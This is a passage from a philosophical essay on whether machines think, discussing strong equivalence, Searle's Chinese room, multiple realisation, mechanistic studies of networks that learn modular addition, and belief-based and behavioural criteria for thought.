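| Wants to get rid of "if", applies rule 6 to both halves at once and hopes to use rule 7 next | Tries rule 7, finds that it needs "or", and applies rule 6 to the left half and then to the right |
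| Has "(not R or not P) and (R or Q)", and sees that rule 7 would almost fit but one R needs a "not" | Has the same expression, tries rule 7 and makes changing the sign of R its next goal |
| Decides that rule 6 should have gone on the left half only, and goes back to do that | Applies rule 6 to the right half again, which changes the sign of R but brings back the "if" |
| Tries rule 7, notices that the "if" blocks it and feels lost | Tries rule 7, finds that the "if" blocks it and abandons this line |

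The student and the program considered the same rules in nearly the same order and reached the same dead end. A program that only had to find a correct proof could have done so without reaching that dead end, so the match is evidence about procedure. Newell and Simon also reported two differences. The student dealt with both halves at once, while GPS could only take them one after the other. The student also went back to correct an earlier decision, and nothing in GPS corresponded to that.

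Differences like these told researchers how to improve the program. But if researchers adjust a program after every mismatch, it will eventually fit the student they recorded, whether or not it works the way people do. A fair test therefore needs new people and new problems. The comparison also covers only what the student could put into words. For example, the student said that rule 7 looked promising, but didn't say how the rule came to mind.

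### The same procedure and not only the same answers

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn tried to say what a full match would require, and how to get evidence for steps that nobody can report. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, he describes a calculator that takes longer to find the logarithms of large numbers than of small ones, but is especially fast with the logarithm of 1. A natural explanation is that it has stored the answer for 1 and works out the rest. The timing reveals this, which the answers alone could not. Timing could also expose a lookup table small enough to build.

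In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of his 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*, Pylyshyn distinguishes two ways a program can match a person. A program and a person are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also follow the same procedure, built from the same basic operations. A basic operation is one that the mind performs without any further thinking inside it. This condition rules out a model with a single operation called "solve the problem", which would fit every result without explaining any of them.

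Pylyshyn accepted several kinds of evidence for strong equivalence. One was evidence of intermediate states, such as the student's spoken steps or recordings of hand and eye movements. An operation that passes through intermediate thoughts isn't basic. He was cautious about speech because people leave out steps and sometimes invent a justification afterwards.

Errors are also evidence of how a person thinks. A child who writes 52 − 37 = 25 may have taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column. If the same child also writes 81 − 46 = 45, the mistakes form a pattern that indicates which procedure the child is following. The researchers Brown and Burton built a model called BUGGY on this principle. They and their successors had to propose many detailed rules and subprocesses to explain what looked like random, silly mistakes in children's subtraction.

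Pylyshyn gave most attention to time. The useful measure is how the time a task takes changes with the problem. The total time reveals little, because a computer may run the same procedure a million times faster than a brain. Suppose a system has to find a name in a list. If it can go straight to the right place, doubling the list doesn't change the time. If it reads from the top, doubling the list roughly doubles the time. If it has to move back and forth along a paper tape, as in Turing's original design for a computer, doubling the list makes the search take four times as long. Two systems whose times grow in different ways are not using the same procedure, even if they always find the same name.

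Saul Sternberg applied this reasoning to people in 1966. Participants memorised up to six digits and then said whether a new digit was among them. Each extra digit added about 38 milliseconds to the response time, which suggests that people check the digits one by one. The increase was the same whether the answer was yes or no. Someone who stopped on finding the digit would check only about half the list on average, so Sternberg concluded that people go through the whole list even after a match, which they could not have reported if asked.

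Pylyshyn's last criterion is whether an operation changes in a rational way when people learn something new. If it does, thinking must be going on inside it, and the model needs to break it down further. In one familiar optical illusion, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Whatever makes them look unequal doesn't respond to what the person knows, so it may be a fixed part of the mind's equipment.

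A sceptic may object that all this evidence is behaviour, and that more than one model can always fit the same behaviour. Pylyshyn replies that psychologists use different observations for different purposes. The model has to produce the answer, whereas the time taken is evidence of how much work went into producing it. A program that calculated a human reaction time and printed it beside its answer would therefore not count as a good model. He concedes that timing can mislead, because a delay may come from the hardware, and people may take as long as they think they are supposed to, for instance when a psychologist asks them to imagine folding a piece of paper.

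*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* takes the objection further, arguing that reaction times and spoken reports can't favour one computational model over another unless each type of state in the model corresponds to a type of brain state. If so, researchers could still describe M without mentioning neurons, as the proposal requires, but they would have to study neurons to find it.

A test based on strong equivalence would list the operations people use on a task, their order, and how the work grows as the task gets harder. An AI system would pass if its internal steps matched. How closely they would have to match is the problem of grain, and the test would be strict at all but the coarsest grain.

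### Psychology's turn away from behaviourism

Pylyshyn could use such evidence because psychology had changed its rules for how to explain behaviour about 25 years earlier. Behaviourism was the dominant school in American psychology from 1913, when John B. Watson published his manifesto, until the late 1950s. Behaviourists studied how people and animals responded to stimuli, and refused to explain the responses by mental processes. In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) argues that AI research still follows a similar rule, inherited from Turing's test, which judges a machine only by its conversation.

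Konigsberg's main argument starts from the point that a score doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it, as LOOK-UP and EQUATION illustrated. A model may get a sum right because it broke the problem into parts, because it had seen a nearly identical problem, or because the wording gave the answer away. Yet researchers who see a high score often say that the model "reasons" or "understands", which is a claim about the mechanism.

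Konigsberg illustrates how psychology escaped this difficulty with an experiment that Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler published in 1971. They showed people two drawings of block figures and asked whether these were the same object seen from different angles. Their response time rose linearly with the angle between the figures, by roughly one second for every 60 degrees. Comparing lists of features should take the same time at any angle, so people seemed to be turning one figure in their minds. Konigsberg thinks the result left almost no other explanation. Pylyshyn was less sure about mental-imagery experiments in general, since participants may be reproducing the time a real movement would take.

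Konigsberg recommends four changes to how researchers study AI. They should treat a benchmark score as evidence only of performance. They should collect evidence about process, for example by examining circuits or disabling parts of the network. They should work out in advance how different mechanisms would fail. For example, a system that reasons should cope with a familiar type of problem about unfamiliar things, while one that relies on memory should do better with familiar things in an unfamiliar type of problem. Finally, they should watch how abilities develop during training, because sudden improvements and temporary setbacks may distinguish learning a rule from memorising more examples.

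Konigsberg makes a strong case against relying on benchmark scores alone, but overstates it in claiming that evidence from inputs and outputs can never reveal the process that produces the outputs. In one of the paper's own examples, a 2023 experiment by Shi and colleagues, adding an irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems lowered the scores of the models of the time by more than 20 percentage points in some conditions. Konigsberg treats this as going beyond behavioural testing, but the researchers looked only at the models' answers. Psychologists who dropped behaviourism's ban on explaining behaviour by inner processes also learned about those processes largely from well-chosen behaviour.

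Konigsberg also doesn't ask for the *human* process, but the paper contains an argument that helps those who do. Turing pointed out that we can't see into other people's minds either, and still assume that they think. Konigsberg answers that we know much more about other people than their words. They have brains like ours, grew up as we did and share our ancestry. With a machine, the words are almost all we have. If researchers found the human mechanism inside a machine, they would have part of the evidence we have that other people think.

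Konigsberg admits one difference between the two fields. Psychologists knew that people had mental processes and disagreed about whether science could study them. AI researchers also have to decide which internal processes deserve to be called reasoning.

### Causal powers and body chemistry

Everything so far assumes that the mechanism of thought is a procedure, which a machine could follow as well as a person. Some philosophers think this leaves out what matters. John Searle gives the classic argument in *Can Computers Think?* (1984). He imagines sitting in a locked room with baskets of Chinese symbols and an English rule book. People outside pass in more symbols, and the rules say which ones to pass back. Searle doesn't know that the incoming symbols are questions and the outgoing ones are excellent answers. He seems fluent to the people outside, but he understands no Chinese, and following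 the rules will never teach him any.

Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for a mind. A program is defined entirely by the shapes of its symbols and the rules for handling them, whereas thoughts are about something, such as Kansas City or a cold beer. Brains do cause minds, so he argues that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's, just as a diesel engine must be at least as powerful as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast.

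This leaves open the possibility that something other than neurons could think, just as something other than petrol can move a car. Searle accepts that a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person would think. But his argument counts against the proposal in its usual form, because if M is a procedure, a computer that followed it perfectly would be in the same position as the man in the room.

A common reply is that the whole room understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. Searle answers that the whole room has no way of getting from symbols to meanings either. This answer largely repeats his premise. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese, so a whole can evidently understand things that its parts do not. The philosopher David Chalmers has pointed out that a recipe is as formal as a program, but the cake made from it has a texture. Similarly, a computer running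 a program has causal powers that the program on paper lacks, and we can't tell from the definition of "program" what those powers will produce.

Searle's criterion is impractical as a test. We know which power of an engine moves the car and can measure it, but nobody has identified which powers of the brain produce thought, so researchers would not know what to measure in a machine.

In *The brain is not a computer* (2026), Olkowski argues that the brain's signalling is too chemical, too slow and too bound up with the rest of the body for the yes-or-no logic of computing to capture it. She draws on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who traced basic emotions such as fear, rage and care to the brainstem, the oldest part of the brain, and on Mark Solms, who holds that people and animals can be conscious without a cortex. On this view, feeling guides a creature through a new situation.

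Most of this evidence concerns consciousness, and it tends to separate consciousness from thinking. Olkowski reports Panksepp's view that raw feeling comes from the oldest brain structures, thoughts about experience from a higher level, and reflection on those thoughts from the neocortex. If a creature without a cortex can feel but not reflect, feeling isn't enough for thinking. Better evidence that feeling might still be necessary comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied patients with damage to the lower part of the frontal lobes. Some of them scored well on intelligence tests and could list sensible options for dealing with a problem, but felt little about any of the options and made disastrous choices in their own lives. Emotion seems to help people settle on a plan, although these patients could still do much of the reasoning that comes before that.

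A biological test would depend on why biology matters, and Pelczar separates two answers. Block has come to think that the material may count in itself, at least for consciousness. Pelczar quotes him as saying in 2022 that the only systems we are sure are sentient work mainly by converting electrical signals into chemical ones and back. Every present AI system would fail a test for that material. The other answer is that biology matters because of what it does, and that perhaps nothing else can do it. Researchers could then test for the function rather than the chemical. For example, a machine might pass a test for signals that spread widely, last for some time and change how it weighs its options, as some brain chemicals do in people.

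### How to build the test

The most developed method for turning theories about people into a test for AI was designed to test for consciousness. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 colleagues set it out in 2023 in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2025 Butlin, Long and a partly different team presented a more general form of the method in *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems*.

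Experts disagree about which theory of consciousness is right, so the 2023 team drew on several that had some scientific support and that described consciousness in terms of information processing. The team adopted the working assumption that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. Searle and Olkowski reject this assumption, so neither should accept the results.

The next step is to derive properties that a system should have if a theory is true. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared space that makes it available to the whole mind. The team derived four properties from this. A system should have several specialised subsystems working in parallel, and a workspace with limited capacity, so that information has to compete for entry. The workspace should broadcast whatever enters it to all the subsystems. Attention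 should depend on the system's current state, so that the workspace can use the subsystems one after another. The team's full list contained 14 properties, which they called indicators.

Then they study how the system is built and what it does with information, rather than relying on what it says about itself. In 2023 the team considered whether the stream of information running through a language model's layers might be a global workspace. They saw two problems: the stream did not seem to be a bottleneck, and later layers could not send anything back to earlier ones within a single pass.

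Finally, they weigh the results. A system with more of the indicators is a stronger candidate, but an indicator counts for less if the theory behind it is doubtful. The 2023 team concluded that no system at the time was a strong candidate, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with the indicators. The 2025 paper presents the indicators as reasons to raise or lower a probability, not as a definitive checklist.

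The same steps would work for thinking, with some changes. Theories of consciousness try to explain one thing, whereas psychologists mostly have separate theories for abilities such as planning, deduction and analogy. Researchers would therefore need a separate list of indicators for each ability, and they might find that a system plans as people do but does not draw analogies as they do.

Thinking is also easier to test for than consciousness, because it leads to conclusions and plans that researchers can check. They can first test a proposed mechanism on people, using the response times and errors that Pylyshyn recommended. Once they find a similar mechanism in a machine, they can disrupt it and see whether the machine's reasoning gets worse in the way the theory predicts. With a theory of consciousness, it is much less clear what change they should expect.

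GPS shows what an indicator of thinking might look like. Newell and Simon's theory implies that a planner represents the difference between its current situation and its goal, and chooses actions that reduce the difference. Researchers could look for a state inside a language model that represents this difference, alter it, and see whether the model's choice of action changes to match. Success would be weak evidence on its own, because a thermostat also acts on the difference between the present temperature and the desired one. A better indicator would include the other half of the theory, that a planner who can't take the next step makes removing the obstacle a new goal. A thermostat doesn't form new goals in this way, even when an open window keeps the room cold.

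## The case that other mechanisms can also be thinking

A planner could fail the test based on GPS and still plan. For example, a warehouse program could try thousands of sequences of moves in an internal model of the building and keep one that gets the parcel to the door. It could do this without ever representing the difference between its situation and its goal, or making the removal of an obstacle a new goal. It would still reach a plan by working through possibilities, which is a reasonable definition of planning.

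People who generalise from cases like this agree with Block that a machine's process matters, but they think the human process is one example of thinking and that there could be others.

### Multiple realisation

The main support for this view is multiple realisation, the thesis that different mechanisms can produce the same kind of mental state or capacity. Putnam introduced it in the 1960s to argue against the theory that every type of mental state is a type of brain state. In *The nature of mental states*, Putnam (1975) argued that, if the theory were true, a hungry person, a hungry octopus and any hungry creature on another planet would all have to be in the same physical and chemical state. He thought it overwhelmingly likely that at least one mental state shared by different species has a different physical basis in each, which would be enough to refute the theory. He admitted that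 similar structures sometimes evolve separately, since octopuses and mammals have nearly identical eyes that develop from different kinds of cells. But he thought this was unlikely to have happened for every mental state in every species.

Putnam proposed that a mental state is a functional state, meaning one defined by its causes and effects. He imagined a table that lists, for each combination of internal state and sensory input, the probabilities of the creature's possible actions and next states. On this view, an animal is thirsty if it is in a state that makes it look for water and that ends when it has drunk enough. The table doesn't specify what the states are made of.

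In 1974 the philosopher Jerry Fodor extended the argument to sciences such as economics. People have paid each other with shell beads, banknotes and signatures on cheques. An economic law about payments covers all of these, but physics has no law about that particular list of objects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Fodor concluded that a science can be respectable even if its categories don't match any physical category.

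The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* points out that many of these arguments rely on a comparison with software. The command "copy" runs on many kinds of hardware, and no single physical process occurs in all of them. But the program can be the same in each case, so the comparison shows only that the material can vary while the procedure stays fixed. Anyone who looks for the human procedure in a silicon machine already accepts that. People who allow for other mechanisms need the stronger claim that the procedure can vary too. By 1988 Putnam was making that claim against his own earlier theory, arguing that systems in different computational states can share a mental state.

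One reply to Putnam is that his examples are compatible with the theory he attacked, as long as the theory makes a separate claim about each kind of creature. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out that "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" can both be true if they are about different weeks' lotteries. Similarly, hunger could be one brain state in people and another in octopuses. Later philosophers supported Lewis with the example of temperature. In a gas, temperature is the average energy of the molecules' motion. In a plasma it is something else, and even a vacuum, which contains no molecules, can have a temperature. If thinking is like temperature, researchers who discover M will have learned what thinking is in people but will still have to find out what it is in anything else.

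Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro reply differently in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), arguing that real cases of multiple realization are much rarer than philosophers have assumed. In a real case, two things must do the same job in different ways. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design do not qualify, because they pull a cork in the same way. A corkscrew with two wings and a waiter's corkscrew with a single lever might qualify.

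Many famous examples fail one half of this standard or the other. In one set of experiments, researchers redirected nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to a part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets learned to respond to light using this part, but it had developed much of the organisation of ordinary visual tissue, so the mechanism was less different than it first appeared. The ferrets also saw less sharply with it, so the capacity was not quite the same.

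Polger and Shapiro's reply weakens the argument from octopuses but has less force against the possibility of thinking machines, because even if related animals nearly always share mechanisms, a trained network shares no ancestor with them. Polger and Shapiro's standard is still useful for identifying a convincing example, which would be a machine that has the same capacity as a person but uses a procedure that differs in ways that matter.

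### Mechanistic chauvinism

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for treating any difference from the human way of doing a task as proof that the capacity is missing. They sum up the view as "all cognitive kinds are *human* cognitive kinds". They imagine a model that has learned a general method of addition somewhat different from the one people use. A mechanistic chauvinist would have to say that the model can't really add, even if it adds better than people do.

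Millière and Rathkopf hold that competence depends on how general and flexible a system's procedure is. They require content-general computation, a procedure that works the same way whatever its inputs are about. A giant table of memorised sums isn't competent at addition, because it can't answer a sum it doesn't contain. A general method is competent whether or not any person has ever used it. This criterion explains what is wrong with Block's machine without mentioning people, since each entry in its table is useful only for the conversation it records.

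But generality isn't enough for thinking. A pocket calculator has a general method of addition, and few people would say it thinks. Millière and Rathkopf describe what it takes to be competent at a task, so their account must be combined with a view about which competences or kinds of internal state amount to thought.

Many defenders of a human test would argue that human thinking is the right standard because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and models learned from text that people wrote. Millière and Rathkopf also consider this objection, and they agree that research has to start with human thinking. But they treat human capacities as what the philosopher Ali Boyle calls "investigative kinds", which guide what researchers look for first and are not conditions that every thinker must meet. A biologist who knew only birds might begin a study of flight by looking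 for feathers. If the biologist then found a bat, it would be sensible to revise the account of flight.

Researchers would then alternate between using ideas about human capacities to search for mechanisms in models and using what they find to improve those ideas. Millière and Rathkopf expect that this could eventually produce categories made for machines, with no close human equivalents.

Someone who keeps revising the criteria to fit whatever turns up in a model will never find a model that fails. Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they raise the criteria each time a model meets them. Fixing a criterion in advance, as Gilestro demands, can prevent the first problem. Researchers can still revise a criterion after studying one model, provided they then write it down and try it on a different model.

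### A network that adds by rotation

Millière and Rathkopf's imaginary adder has a real counterpart. On a twelve-hour clock, 5 + 9 = 2, because the count starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this modular addition, and it is easy to do with angles. Each hour is 360° ÷ 12 = 30°, so 5 is 150° and 9 is 270°. They add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is 2 o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to do this kind of sum with 113 numbers instead of 12. The network had the same basic design as a language model, but only one layer. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, so it had memorised answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right too.

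The training data contained nothing about angles. When Nanda and colleagues examined the network's weights and internal activity, they found that it was adding by rotation. With the numbers from the twelve-hour clock, its procedure looks like this:

1. *Place each number on a circle.* The point at angle A has coordinates (cos A, sin A). So 5 becomes (−0.87, 0.5) and 9 becomes (0, −1).
2. *Combine the two points.* The network uses two identities from school trigonometry, cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. These give 0.5 and 0.87, the coordinates of the point at 60°.
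3. *Score every possible answer.* The score is the cosine of the angle between that point and the answer's own place on the circle. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1. The highest score wins.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score less than 0.002 higher than its neighbours. The network avoids this problem by adding up the scores from five circles, because only the right answer gets a top score on all of them. The numbers go round these circles 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times. On the circle with 35 turns, neighbouring numbers are far apart, but an answer that is 42 too high lands almost on top of the right one. On the circle with 42 turns, that answer is 140° away from the right one.

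Nanda and colleagues confirmed the explanation by removing frequencies from the network. Its accuracy fell to the level of guessing without the five frequencies that correspond to these circles, but improved slightly when they removed all the others.

It seems unreasonable to deny that the network is adding. Its method gives the right answer for sums it has never seen, because turning through one angle and then another combines angles exactly as modular addition combines numbers. A person working out what time it will be nine hours after five o'clock might count round the dial, or add 5 and 9 and subtract 12, but hardly anyone would multiply cosines, as the network does. The network therefore also comes close to meeting Polger and Shapiro's standard, since it does the same job as a person in a relevantly different way.

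The example is less decisive about thinking, because nobody has defined thinking the way mathematicians have defined modular addition. Their definition is exact but doesn't specify a method, so anything that reliably gives the right sums for the right sort of reason can count as doing modular addition. If "thinking" names a job that a system can do, as "adding" does, then the example is a good model for it. If "thinking" works like "gold" and names whatever process goes on in people, then a network that reached good conclusions by another process would not be thinking, just as pyrite is not gold. The network in the example proves that training can produce a general procedure that no human teacher would have chosen, but it doesn't settle which of these "thinking" means.

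Millière and Rathkopf also conclude from the way the network learned that it had a competence before its performance showed it. Its rotation procedure had already formed before its accuracy on new sums rose sharply. Memorised answers were still interfering with the procedure, and accuracy rose only as training removed them.

### The problem of grain

Networks can learn to add in different ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on sums with 59 numbers and found a second procedure. Their paper, *The Clock and the Pizza*, calls the method above the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network places the two numbers on a circle as before, then finds the point halfway between them. On a twelve-hour clock, the point halfway between 5 and 9 lies in the direction of 7, at 210°. Doubling that gives 420°, which is again 60°, or 2. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 2 has its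 halfway point on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to find which thin slice of the circle the point falls in.

The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock doesn't. If the two numbers are directly opposite each other, like 1 and 7, the halfway point is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. Networks make up for this by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. The weakness also affects the output. A Pizza network's score for the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are, which is a kind of evidence Pylyshyn would have recognised.

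Small changes in design determined which procedure a network learned. The Clock requires multiplication, which attention makes easy. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention to weight every input equally, the network learned the Pizza instead.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, disagree that the procedures are really different. They compare both to an ancient method for identifying a number from its remainders. Suppose someone picks a number below 91 and reveals only that it leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Many numbers fit each clue, but only 10 fits both. According to McCracken and colleagues, Clock and Pizza networks both use approximate clues of this kind. Each unit responds to a group of possible answers that are close together on one of the circles, and the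 right answer is the one the groups share. They found the same pattern in networks of several designs, with between one and four layers.

So a Clock network and a Pizza network follow two procedures or one, depending on how finely they are described, and both descriptions are correct. Whether a network seems to have a tidy procedure can also depend on the terms researchers use. Networks that learn modular multiplication looked very complicated until June 2026, when *The Discrete-Log Clock* analyzed them with a mathematical tool designed for multiplication instead of the usual one for addition. Analyzed this way, the procedure is simple. The network turns each number into a kind of logarithm and adds the logarithms, which is how a slide rule multiplies.

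Grain is a much bigger problem for a test for minds than for a description of an adding network, and *Troubles with Functionalism* (Block, 1978) explains why. Functionalists like Putnam had accused their rivals of describing the mind at the wrong level, and Block argued that functionalists had the same problem. If they describe the mind in as much detail as a complete human psychology would, they exclude any creature whose mind works differently, which Block calls chauvinism. If they leave out the detail, they include things that plainly have no mind, which he calls liberalism. He imagines a rich man who takes control of Bolivia's economy and arranges its loans and payments to follow the same abstract pattern of inputs, states and outputs as a person's mind. On a sufficiently coarse description, the Bolivian economy would then have a mind. Shevlin has raised the same problem for theories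 of consciousness, calling it the "specificity problem".

Working memory, which holds information in mind while someone uses it, is a good test case. Most adults can hold only about four separate items at once if they can't rehearse or group them. Suppose that M turns out to include working memory. There are at least three ways to write that into a criterion:

| Version of the criterion | What it lets in or keeps out |
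|---|---|
| The system keeps intermediate results and uses them later | A pocket calculator passes |
| The system has a store so small that information must compete for a place in it | Many language models might fail, because they can draw on thousands of words at once |
| The store holds about four items | A person who could hold twelve would fail |

The third version is too detailed. Young children can hold fewer items in mind than adults, and a shopper with a written list can manage far more than four, but all of them think. This suggests that a description of thinking should include a feature only if changing that feature in people makes their thinking break down.

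The rule doesn't settle whether to choose the second version, because nobody has ever had an unlimited working memory. The limit may be just a shortage of space, in which case a system without it would simply think better. Or it may matter because people who can't attend to everything have to choose what's important, group details into larger units and take one step at a time, and perhaps that is a large part of thinking. Butlin, Long and their colleagues took a view of consciousness that resembles the second version when they made a limited-capacity workspace one of their indicators. To find out whether the same is true of thinking, researchers would need to know what the limit contributes to human thought, not just how large it is.

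### Criteria from belief, desire and intention

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, the philosophers Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue that when reasoning models imitate a person thinking aloud, this is a form of reasoning, although the models lack a person's common sense and experience of the world and are more easily thrown off as a result. They would ask whether a model's reasoning is "human-level" rather than whether it is "human-like".

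That avoids the problem of grain, but Kempt and Lavie accept that a model can reason without having mental states or representations in any demanding sense. If thinking means working with internal states that stand for things, such a model would be reasoning without thinking. Kempt and Lavie also rely heavily on the models' chains of thought, which may be inaccurate.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, the states people ordinarily use to explain each other's behaviour. They take their criteria from philosophical theories about the roles these states play rather than from research on how the brain produces them. Five of the criteria concern whether a system's internal states represent anything. Much of the evidence comes from a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone.

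| What a theory of representation requires | Evidence that Goldstein and Levinstein offer |
|---|---|
| Internal states carry information about the world | From the Othello model's internal activity alone, a simple program could tell whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7% |
| The states cause the system's behaviour | When researchers altered the model's internal record of the board, its predicted moves changed to match |
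| The states interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning | The model could find permissible moves even on boards that no legal game can reach |
| The structure of the states mirrors what they represent | GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that had only ever processed text, could work out numerical codes for blues from examples of reds |
| A process of selection gave the states their function | Training keeps the weights that reduce errors, much as natural selection keeps useful traits |

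Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models meet all five requirements. The evidence for the first two is good, because researchers altered the states as well as reading them. But the evidence in the table comes from different models, so it doesn't establish that any one model meets all five.

The third requirement also raises the problem of grain again. One of Goldstein and Levinstein's examples of systematic reasoning is the network that adds by rotation, and multiplying cosines resembles ordinary reasoning only if both are described very loosely. They admit that there may be no fact about how closely a system has to match ordinary patterns of reasoning. They allow that a robot vacuum cleaner might meet some of the requirements to some degree, though much less fully than a language model. They also report evidence against another of their examples, the Othello model, which other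 researchers think picks its moves partly with thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones.

Beliefs and desires also have to guide action, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models meet this condition. Software agents built on language models now divide large programming jobs into smaller ones, write a plan, follow it and change it when a step fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a file contains an error and intends to fix it. But its goals come from the user's instructions, and it usually begins each session with no memory of earlier ones. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious problem is instability. If slightly rewording a question makes a model behave quite differently, it is hard to say what the model wants.

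Each conversation may involve a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another is writing. Alternatively, a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lead to different behaviour in different conversations. Researchers could investigate this by having models play the same strategic games under many different instructions and checking whether their plans stay coherent.

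A model without stable desires might still be able to think, since a person can reach a conclusion about a crossword clue without wanting very much. Representation is harder to do without, and Goldstein and Levinstein have better evidence for it than for desires. Their method has an advantage over a human template because they give a reason for including each feature. But they rely on conflicting theories, and a reader who rejects the theory behind a requirement has no reason to care whether a model meets it.

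### Whether similar behaviour makes similar mechanisms likely

The choice between a human test and a broader one would matter less if capable systems all ended up working in the same way. Putnam thought that when two creatures behave alike, we have at least some reason to suspect that their functional organisation is similar, and much less reason to suspect that their physical details are. In 2026, researchers disagreed in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* about how far this holds for language. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald had argued in an article that linguists can learn from language models, and *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) is their reply to other researchers' commentaries on it.

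Futrell and Mahowald expect some convergence between models and people. The argument, called the contravariance principle, is that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it well. A stone of almost any shape works as a paperweight, but aircraft built to cross an ocean look much alike. Using language is very hard, so two systems that do it well probably have something in common inside.

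The commentator Resnik doubts that the principle applies. He argues that language is hard largely because it breaks down into very different, smaller problems, such as recognising sounds, working out grammar and guessing what a speaker means. A collection of easier problems leaves more room for variety. If a task has ten parts and each part has two good solutions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to do the whole task. Resnik imagines aliens who learn to write human language by reading everything people have ever written, and asks why we should expect the processes inside them to correspond to ours. Sharks and dolphins, for example, both hunt fish, but sharks can sense their prey's electric fields while dolphins listen for echoes. In another commentary, Nair and Phillips also warn that a system can match people's behaviour without matching the computations people carry out at each step of understanding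 a sentence.

Futrell and Mahowald answer that the division of language into separate problems has been exaggerated, since people seem to use grammar, meaning and context together as they read or listen. They also point to research that has found that language models contain some of the structures linguists describe, such as phrases nested inside other phrases. As for the sharks, they say that scientists who were dolphins would learn a great deal from studying a shark, including which parts of their own way of hunting are essential.

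That last answer is a good reason to study language models, but it doesn't show that convergence is likely, because a shark is instructive for its differences from a dolphin. Futrell and Mahowald accept that convergence has to be checked in each case. The adding networks are consistent with their principle but don't confirm it. The principle would predict more than one solution for an easy task like modular addition, and Zhong and colleagues found more than one. If a language model does share a mechanism with people, the reason may be its training on human writing rather than the difficulty of the task.

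The two sides may also have different levels of detail in mind. A shark and a dolphin use different senses, but both pick up a signal from the prey, work out its direction and turn towards it. The two animals have converged if hunting is described in those steps, but not if the description includes their sense organs. Anyone predicting whether a language model will turn out to contain M therefore has to say how much detail M includes.

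## The case that mechanism does not decide the question

Some philosophers think we can decide whether a machine thinks without finding out what M is or whether the machine contains it. Many of them judge by behaviour, meaning what a system says and does across a wide range of situations. Others ask whether a system's conclusions follow from its evidence. The two approaches can lead to opposite verdicts on the same chatbot.

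### Turing's question and its replacement

In 1950 Turing called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and proposed asking instead whether a machine could pass for a person in typed conversation. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) points out that Turing compared this conversation to an oral examination, in which an examiner asks further questions to find out whether a student understands the subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". Turing imagined a machine that had written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan.

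The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal the brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. In practice, people follow what Turing called the polite convention that everyone thinks, and he saw no reason to hold machines to a higher standard.

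Rapaport thinks the test is as much about the judge as the machine. Turing wrote in 1948 that whether we regard something as intelligent depends partly on "our own state of mind and training". Rapaport compares this to a televised cooking contest, where a dish with blue cheese will do badly if the judge hates blue cheese. The judge in the test responds only to the system's answers, not to how it produces them. Rapaport argues that whether people think a language model is intelligent matters more than whether it "really" is, because their belief determines whether they trust it. When he searched for the actor David Alan Grier, Google's AI summary merged two men with the same name, describing an actor and comedian who was also a professor of science policy. A reader who trusted the summary would have believed this.

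Rapaport still gives mechanism some role. He wants expert judges to be sceptical, and lists 18 things they should look for. Some are abilities, such as making plans and carrying them out. He said in January 2026 that models lacked this ability, but software agents now have it, and he had warned that the list might date quickly. He also marks models down for how they work, because their inferences don't come from a "reasoning module" and their changes of mind don't come from a "belief revision module". It is also hard to judge how far to trust a system without considering how it works, since a machine that has memorised good answers deserves less trust on a new problem than one that can work them out.

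### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in detail by assuming that it has them and does what makes sense given them, and that nothing we found inside it could show otherwise. He called making this assumption taking the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but it is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will do whatever makes sense.

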